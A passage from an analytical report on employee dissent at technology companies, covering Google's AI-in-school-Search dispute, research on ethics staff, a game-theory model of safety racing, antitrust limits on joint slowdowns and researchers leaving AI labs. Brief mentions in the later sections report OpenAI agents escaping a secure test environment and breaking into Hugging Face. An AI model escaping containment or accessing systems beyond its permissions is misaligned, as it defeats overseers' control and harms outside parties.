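Some test results supported the critics. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for children, gave AI Overviews and AI Mode its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk". The features completed all 180 homework assignments that Common Sense tried and failed in all five categories of severe harm. Those failures included missing signs of suicide risk. The homework result shows how easily a student could cheat, but it doesn't measure how many do or how much less they learn. Missing signs of suicide risk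 is a more serious problem for a school, because a school that turns on Search would knowingly be giving that product to children.

Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, urged schools to turn off both AI and Google Search and find alternatives that collected less data, rather than rely on an AI-free version from Google. Switching would weaken Google's bargaining position, but a district would have to choose another search engine, check its filters and retrain teachers.

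### The employees' petition

The Alphabet Workers Union published a petition called "Let Students Search" on 19 November, 16 days after the announcement. *More than 500 Google workers petition over schools Search rule* (Young, 2026) reports that the petition asked Google to let schools turn off the AI features in Search and keep the rest. The union addressed the petition to Pichai, Phillips and Elizabeth Hamon Reid, the head of Search. Bloomberg counted more than 540 signatures from employees and contractors, and Carrillo and Schmitz reported more than 550.

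The petition argued that the policy contradicted Google's mission of making the world's information universally accessible, and that educators should decide how to bring AI into their lessons. Parul Koul, a software engineer and the union's president, said workers had built Search to help people find information and did not want Google to use it "to override the judgment of the teachers and students who rely on it".

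The union also warned that Google could lose the trust of schools, the education team's main customers, and that lost business would threaten jobs. Rob Rose, an engineer on that team, said the damage "lands on the workers who build and support these products". Staff had not made this argument in the disputes over military contracts, where refusing the work would have cost Google revenue. The warning about jobs gave employees who had no strong view on AI in classrooms a reason to sign.

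The number of signatures was still small. Alphabet had nearly 191,000 employees in July 2026, according to Quartz (2026), so at most about one in 350 employees signed, since the signatories may have included contractors. By comparison, more than 4,500 workers had signed a petition for job protections that month. The union had about 1,400 members. The school petition's signatories included people who worked on the product and could tell managers what an AI-free option would involve. Google's leaders would find it harder to dismiss them as uninformed, but the petition contained no technical evidence that such an option was feasible.

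### The position in early December 2026

Google has not agreed to offer schools Search without AI. A spokesperson told EdSurge that the plan "isn't final" and that Google might still adjust it in response to feedback, as Young reported on 25 November. Google has promised schools more details before the controls take effect.

Merod reported on 1 December that large school systems were taking a firmer position, and a week later Altavena described resistance in Chicago, Los Angeles and elsewhere. Software companies were competing to sell districts tools to get around the policy. If the tools work, a school could turn on Search and hide the AI answers, which is roughly what the petition requested. But the school might have to pay for the tool and rely on Google not to change its pages in a way that broke it.

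The petition has so far produced no change by the standard used for the other cases. Google's statement that the policy isn't final might reflect the employees' objections, but districts, parents and a senator were already pressing the company when the petition appeared, and Google had said from the start that details would follow.

### Why Meta gave way faster

| | Meta, 2025 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
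| Evidence | A leaked document that Meta confirmed was genuine | A public policy, with disputed effects on learning |
| Legal exposure | State investigations, an FTC inquiry and a lawsuit already heading for trial | Complaints about monopoly power and a senator's letter |
| Cost of giving way | Almost nothing to delete the passages, more to suspend teenagers' access | A separate version of Search, and fewer students using its AI |
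| Main objectors | Journalists, senators and attorneys general | School districts, parents, teachers and a minority of staff |
| Result | Reversal of the rule, followed by limits on teenagers' use | No change on AI in Search by early December |

The evidence against Meta was clear. Its rules let a chatbot flirt with a child, which almost nobody would defend, and Meta didn't try to. Google's critics had to argue about how AI summaries affect children's thinking, and teachers disagree about that. Google had also published its policy, so a leak could not have embarrassed it by revealing private rules that contradicted its public statements.

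Khan's accusation may still matter legally. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, so the company has reason to worry about appearing to use Search to push another product. But someone would have to bring a case about schools and show that Search and its AI features are separate products. Google's claim that they are deeply integrated would be part of its defence, so the company has a reason not to separate them voluntarily.

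The companies differed even more in what they stood to lose. Meta could delete a few passages from its chatbot rules without changing a product that adults used. It did not suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until five months later, when a trial was approaching. If Google offered schools a version of Search without AI, it would be conceding that Search can work without a feature it has made central to the product, and other customers might then ask for the same option. Golin believes that Google wants to build "lifetime brand loyalty" among students. If he is right, an AI-free version would keep students from forming some of the habits Google wants them to form, even if it were cheap to build.

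School districts have an advantage that Meta's critics lacked, because they are customers who can leave. That threat is limited for a district that depends on Chromebooks and Classroom, which are much harder to replace than the search engine. The districts also objected before Google's policy took effect, so Google can still revise it without taking anything away from students. Children were already using Meta's chatbots by the time Reuters saw the company's rules.

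## Research on dissent, competition and self-regulation

Google's reviewers could not stop Bard's launch, and Meta's safety staff reportedly failed to get parents a way to turn off its chatbots. Researchers who surveyed and interviewed technology workers found that staff at many other companies similarly lacked authority, mostly because of how companies organise and reward work. Game theory offers another explanation, that a company holding back a product may lose ground to a rival that doesn't.

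### What engineers and ethics staff report

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they worked on, and what happened next. They collected 115 survey responses between May and August 2022, and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concern was military use, which 17 people described, while 14 described invasions of privacy.

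Narrow objections were easier to resolve than broad ones. One engineer raised a problem in software that simulated construction cranes. His company was nervous after several well-known crane accidents, so it investigated and found a data entry error. Another engineer objected to his employer's entire business, payday lending. He saw no point in raising this because he would have been asking the founders to close the company, and he expected them to answer, "Alright, leave, I guess."

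Microsoft's record fits this pattern. Its testers got the company to tighten the filter on an image generator before release, but employees who questioned putting a chatbot in a search engine did not even get a delay.

Widder and colleagues also found that money worries and insecure immigration status limited how far people could press a concern. An engineer whose visa depends on her job may have to leave the country if she is fired for refusing a task, while a colleague with citizenship and savings risks a few months without pay.

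For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. These staff were employed to raise ethical concerns about AI. Product teams were usually friendly to them, but they rarely had the power to require a change.

Launch dates were one obstacle. A former ethics worker said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when it might interfere with a launch. Product teams often asked for advice only after training a model, when any serious change could mean missing the deadline.

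Companies also judged product teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and expected equally firm numbers from ethics staff. An intern at a large company had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it, but he never saw anyone find such proof.

The same intern had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. Ethics staff without formal power depend on engineers who know and trust them, and a reorganisation can break up those relationships. Google moved responsibility teams repeatedly between 2022 and 2026, so its reviewers probably lost useful contacts even when there was a good reason for the move.

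Some staff coped by choosing their words carefully. One almost never said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. This approach works when the harm is also a product defect, such as a voice assistant misunderstanding some accents, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the company should drop the product.

Ali and colleagues call the result "decoupling", meaning that a company's published policies have little connection to its daily practice or to outcomes. They also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. A few interviewees described, and mostly liked, a stronger arrangement with compulsory impact assessments early in a project and a committee that had to approve sensitive uses. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard works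 in much the same way, though it did not hold back the release of Bing chat.

These findings are partly dated, because Widder's team closed its survey three months before ChatGPT appeared and Ali's team observed industry events in 2022. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers. More than half regretted the social impact of something they had worked on at their current company, and 74% said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a security tool that monitors citizens. The 74% figure measures only what developers say they would do, and someone willing to build such a feature could still argue against it first.

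The survey came from researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), who work at the same two institutions, found in *A New Digital Divide?* that Silicon Valley developers often face ethical dilemmas and pressure from above. They may have been describing the same survey, so their paper may not add independent support.

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners and found that people from marginalised groups reported ethical concerns more often than others. Ali and colleagues had found that such staff also took greater personal risks when they spoke up. If both findings hold, companies get many of their warnings from staff who risk more than their colleagues by giving them.

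### The limits of interviews and collected cases

Widder's team recruited volunteers through Twitter, programmers' message boards, channels about software ethics and the blog of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, an essay on that blog, Widder (2022) urged engineers to ask how others might use their software, and ended by inviting readers to take a survey about ethical concerns. People who finish an essay like that probably worry about ethics more than the average programmer. The researchers acknowledged that their results could not show how common any concern was.

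Ali's team contacted more than 150 people to get its 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The study therefore probably missed some of the people with the most restrictive contracts. Nobody knows whether those people had worse experiences or just more cautious employers.

Other researchers have collected public cases. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) classifies 150 documented collective actions by technology workers and looks closely at several successful campaigns. According to Widder and colleagues, Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan gathered examples from blue-collar and white-collar workers and examined workers' claims that they should have a role in governing AI.

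Collections of documented cases show which tactics people have tried, but they can't show how often dissent works, because nobody documents most objections. Suppose employees raise 1,000 objections in a year, 900 privately and 100 in public, and companies give way on 10 of the public ones. A researcher who counts only the public cases finds a success rate of 10%. With the same public record, the true rate would be 46% if managers quietly accepted 450 of the private objections, and about 2% if they accepted only nine.

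Another drawback of studying successful campaigns is that failed ones may have used the same methods. Google employees circulated petitions against both Project Maven and the 2026 Pentagon agreement, but got much of what they wanted on Maven and nothing on the agreement.

To measure properly how often recommendations to delay or change a product succeed, researchers would need a company's own record of every such recommendation and its outcome. Ali and colleagues cite a survey that comes a little closer, in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. But the survey figure doesn't show how often recommendations are ignored, because it includes auditors who had only one ignored.

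### Why competition weakens restraint

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, explained in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) how companies could neglect safety even if they would all prefer to be careful. When one company cuts its safety work to move faster, it improves its own chance of being first and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut their safety work too. They may all end up in the same positions as before, but with riskier products.

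In an invented numerical example of the problem, two companies, Alder and Birch, have each built a chatbot with known faults. Each can release it now or delay for six months to fix it. The numbers represent each outcome's value to each company, including profits, reputation and its leaders' wish to avoid doing harm.

| | Birch delays | Birch releases |
|---|---|---|
| Alder delays | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 1, Birch 4 |
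| Alder releases | Alder 4, Birch 1 | Alder 2, Birch 2 |

If Birch delays, Alder gets 4 by releasing and 3 by delaying. If Birch releases, Alder gets 2 by releasing and 1 by delaying. Alder does better by releasing in either case, and so does Birch. Both therefore release and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had delayed.

More trust between the companies would not alone change this. Let *p* be the probability Alder assigns to Birch delaying. Delaying is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, to Alder, and releasing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Releasing is worth 1 more whatever *p* is, so Alder would release even if it were certain that Birch would delay.

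#### What dissent changes

Dissent can lower the payoff from a release. Engineers might resign, recruits might turn down offers, and newspapers might publish leaked memos. If all this reduces Alder's payoff from releasing by 0.5, releasing still beats delaying in both cases, by 3.5 to 3 and by 1.5 to 1. Alder therefore releases, and its staff have hurt the company without changing its decision.

If dissent would reduce Alder's payoff from releasing by 1.5, that payoff becomes 2.5 or 0.5, depending on what Birch does, and delaying becomes Alder's best choice in either case. The same is true of any reduction greater than 1.

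But Birch's staff have not objected, so Birch still does better by releasing its chatbot. Birch gets 4 and Alder gets 1. The public faces one faulty chatbot instead of two, but Alder is worse off than if its staff had kept quiet, and its managers can say that caution only helped a competitor. Their argument would be stronger if the engineers who resigned from Alder joined Birch.

If dissent also reduced Birch's payoff from releasing by 1.5, both companies would delay and each would get 3. Both would be better off than with no dissent at all. Neither would lose the 1.5, because the threat alone would have stopped the release.

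On this reasoning, staff who organise across several companies are more likely to succeed than staff who petition only their own. By April 2026, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, so Google's employees were in the same position as Alder's staff. The "Right to Warn" letter, which asked every AI company to accept the same principles, was closer to this cross-company approach, as was Mikita Balesni's work on an agreement between several AI companies.

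A law could have the same effect if it fined both companies more than 1 for releasing too early. Askell and colleagues thought this kind of pressure was the most plausible reason drug companies don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug costly for any company that sells it.

#### Where the example is too simple

The example assumes that a company gains by being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that this may be wrong for AI, because a later entrant can learn from the first company's research and mistakes. If so, releasing alone might be worth less than 4, and waiting would be easier.

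Alder and Birch also choose only once, whereas real companies release products year after year. Suppose each waits as long as the other does, but releases early in every later round once the other has done so. Alder would gain 1 by releasing early and then lose 1 in every later round, when it would get 2 instead of 3. Waiting is the better choice for Alder if the chance of another round after each one is more than 50%. Very fast progress in AI weakens this incentive, because a company that expects one release to decide the race has little reason to care about later rounds.

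The table includes the public's losses only if they also harm the companies. A six-month delay might therefore be too short for everyone else, even if it suits both Alder and Birch.

Industries have sometimes escaped such races by regulating themselves. Askell and colleagues compared Responsible Care, a programme of the US chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects nuclear plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear programme more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties. The chemical programme lacked such a regulator, a weakness shared by the promises AI companies made at the White House and in Seoul.

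### The legal limit on joint restraint

The simplest solution for Alder and Birch would be to agree to wait. But the same table could describe two companies that agree to keep their prices high, since each earns more if neither undercuts the other. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent such agreements because customers benefit from price competition, although they may suffer when companies fail to cooperate on safety. A court has to distinguish safety agreements from price-fixing, and companies have an obvious motive to describe a profitable slowdown as a safety measure.

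On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk's SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes their claim that the executives' statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable.

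They also cite a statement that senior employees of several AI companies signed in July. The signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, the pressure Alder faces, and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Staff who organise across companies therefore run the risk that their words can become evidence against their employers, a risk the example leaves out.

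The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that the world's most powerful technology companies should not settle AI safety through "private self-serving agreements". This concern is reasonable, because an agreement among four large companies to slow down could also protect them from smaller competitors.

The plaintiffs will find it harder to prove an agreement. US courts usually require more evidence than similar behavior by rivals, and four executives supporting the same idea in public may not be enough. Even if the plaintiffs prove an agreement, good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei had anticipated the problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated the companies' talks "or at least" enabled them.

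According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Slowing down alone is the choice that leaves Alder with 1, but companies sometimes make it. A week after the lawsuit, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. Like dissent, such an incident makes carrying on less attractive, so a pause is easier to justify to shareholders.

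### What gives staff leverage

In the example, dissent works only if it harms the company enough. In practice, the harm depends largely on how hard the objectors are to replace. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, thought this explained much of AI activists' early success. He reviewed activism from 2013 to 2019, when estimates of the number of people with AI skills ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 worldwide. Specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Hassabis had advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because "there aren't enough researchers to go around".

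Maven was Belfield's main corporate example, but he also described other cases. In April 2018, 50 signatories promised to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre that they feared would develop autonomous weapons. The university soon said it would not work on them. That November, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment. The protest helped end a rule that forced full-time staff to take complaints to private arbitration.

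Belfield also thought companies selling to the public were easier to embarrass than those with a few large clients. Google depends on people choosing to use its services, while Palantir, which sells data analysis to governments and businesses, depends on big contracts. Customers later cancelled OpenAI subscriptions over its Pentagon deal, which supports Belfield's point. Google's Pentagon work makes it a little more like Palantir.

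He said that employees, managers and the US government each had to agree before American companies would widely work on military AI. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) similarly argues that AI researchers and engineers are "geopolitical actors" whose organising can support formal regulation. In April 2026, Google and the Pentagon agreed terms even though some staff objected. Employees may still influence such decisions, but they no longer have anything like a veto.

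Belfield had warned that staff would lose bargaining power if the supply of skilled people grew faster than demand. That loss still seemed distant in May 2022, when Widder wrote that engineers with unresolved concerns could find other work with "only a small if any gap in employment or pay cut". In January 2023, Google announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs.

#### The July 2026 petition

On 16 July 2026, more than 100 Google employees rallied outside the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Union leaders delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures to Sundar Pichai and three other executives, as ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reported.

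The signatories did not ask Google to stop laying people off. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Google員工連署籲提高裁員透明度 逾4,500人支持改善資遣制度* (2026), lists what they wanted:

- severance pay at least as good as in the 2023 layoffs;
- a chance to leave voluntarily before Google forced anyone out;
- performance ratings without fixed quotas;
- some severance in the form of longer employment, so that people would keep their health insurance and work visas for a while.

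They gave Google two weeks to reply, and five days after the rally it had not formally done so.

When employees asked for these protections, Google's parent, Alphabet, had taken in $109.9 billion in its latest quarter and was worth $4.3 trillion, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026). Insurance and visas are the kind of practical worry that Widder's team found kept engineers from pressing ethical concerns.

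By early May, about 1,000 people had signed the letter against the Pentagon agreement, less than a quarter as many as signed the July petition. This doesn't prove that fear kept the rest from signing, since some employees support military work and almost everyone would like better severance. Job insecurity can also bring employees together. The July petition put the union in contact with thousands of colleagues who might listen to it on other subjects, and four months later the union published its petition on Search in schools.

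Automation could weaken staff further. Krzywdzinski (2026) surveyed software developers in several countries for *What do software developers think about the automation of their work* and found that they expected AI to automate much more of their work within five years. Most were still cautiously optimistic about their job prospects, but those whose work was already highly automated were significantly more worried. If more developers end up in that position, fewer managers will fear threats to resign.

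Leading researchers have more leverage than other employees because companies still compete fiercely for them. This is why Alex Turner concentrated on Jeff Dean in his campaign against the Pentagon deal. Fewer employees probably have leverage now than in 2018, when thousands of ordinary engineers were hard to replace.

### Whether to stay or leave

Several well-known people have decided they could do more from outside the companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He said Google had acted very responsibly, so he was not protesting a particular decision. He was 75 and famous, which made leaving much easier for him than for a junior engineer.

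Employees who left in 2026 were more critical. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

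On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, who had helped develop the methods behind modern AI, published an open letter to researchers in the field. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough, because they sometimes conflicted with the main goal of getting the next model out more easily. Bengio admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. He also had an interest in the outcome, because he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and needs researchers. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

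#### The case for staying

Bengio conceded that employees have far more information and resources than the public, and the other cases support him. Tomek Korbak could help investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because he worked at OpenAI, and Shane Jones could describe the faults in Microsoft's reporting channels because he had used them. Some safety research also needs access to unreleased models.

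Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August, wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped because "less conscientious people take their place" if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue (Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). His former manager, Evan Hubinger, has stayed at Anthropic although he thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone.

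Whether the replacement argument holds depends on the job. Suppose a safety researcher finds ten serious faults a year and her successor would find seven. If she leaves, the company finds three fewer faults a year. If she joins an outside evaluator and finds four a year that the company would have missed, her move does slightly more good than harm. If the company gives the evaluator no access, she finds none and the move is a loss.

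If an engineer who makes models more powerful leaves and the company can't replace him, its work slows down a little, so Bengio's advice seems stronger for these engineers than for safety staff. But he addressed it to people who put safety first, many of whom work on safety. If everyone who puts safety first left, the remaining staff would on average be less worried about the risks, and fewer people would sign the next internal petition.

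#### The case against staying

People who stay can easily overestimate their influence. The ethics staff Ali's team interviewed had access and goodwill, but product managers could still ignore them. Money also makes it harder to judge fairly. Andrew Duca, who runs a software company, told IT Brew that people who earn a million dollars or more will overlook a great deal. Bengio quotes Coxon describing a mood of near-resignation at Anthropic, where people accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

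Each company makes the same argument, "someone worse would do it," about its competitors. One researcher who resigns may change little, just as Alder changes little by waiting alone, but a company would struggle if half its researchers left together. A public appeal like Bengio's might help people coordinate. Resigning together also generally doesn't expose employees to the antitrust suits that companies risk when they agree to slow down.

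It is hard to tell what the resignations have achieved. Google announced Bard's expansion to 180 countries the same month Hinton's departure became public. Coxon's resignation may have had more effect, since Amodei published his call for a slowdown three days after TIME ran Coxon's account. But the Hugging Face break-in and the senior employees' joint statement had come in July, and Amodei may have started writing before Coxon resigned.

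Benton chose a middle course and took a job at METR, the outside evaluator. He thought governments would not be willing to restrain AI as long as only the companies could see how fast it was advancing, and he wanted to show that independent checks were possible. His plan depends on companies giving evaluators access and letting staff talk to them. A few weeks later OpenAI fired Korbak, who says the company's reason was how he had communicated with METR.
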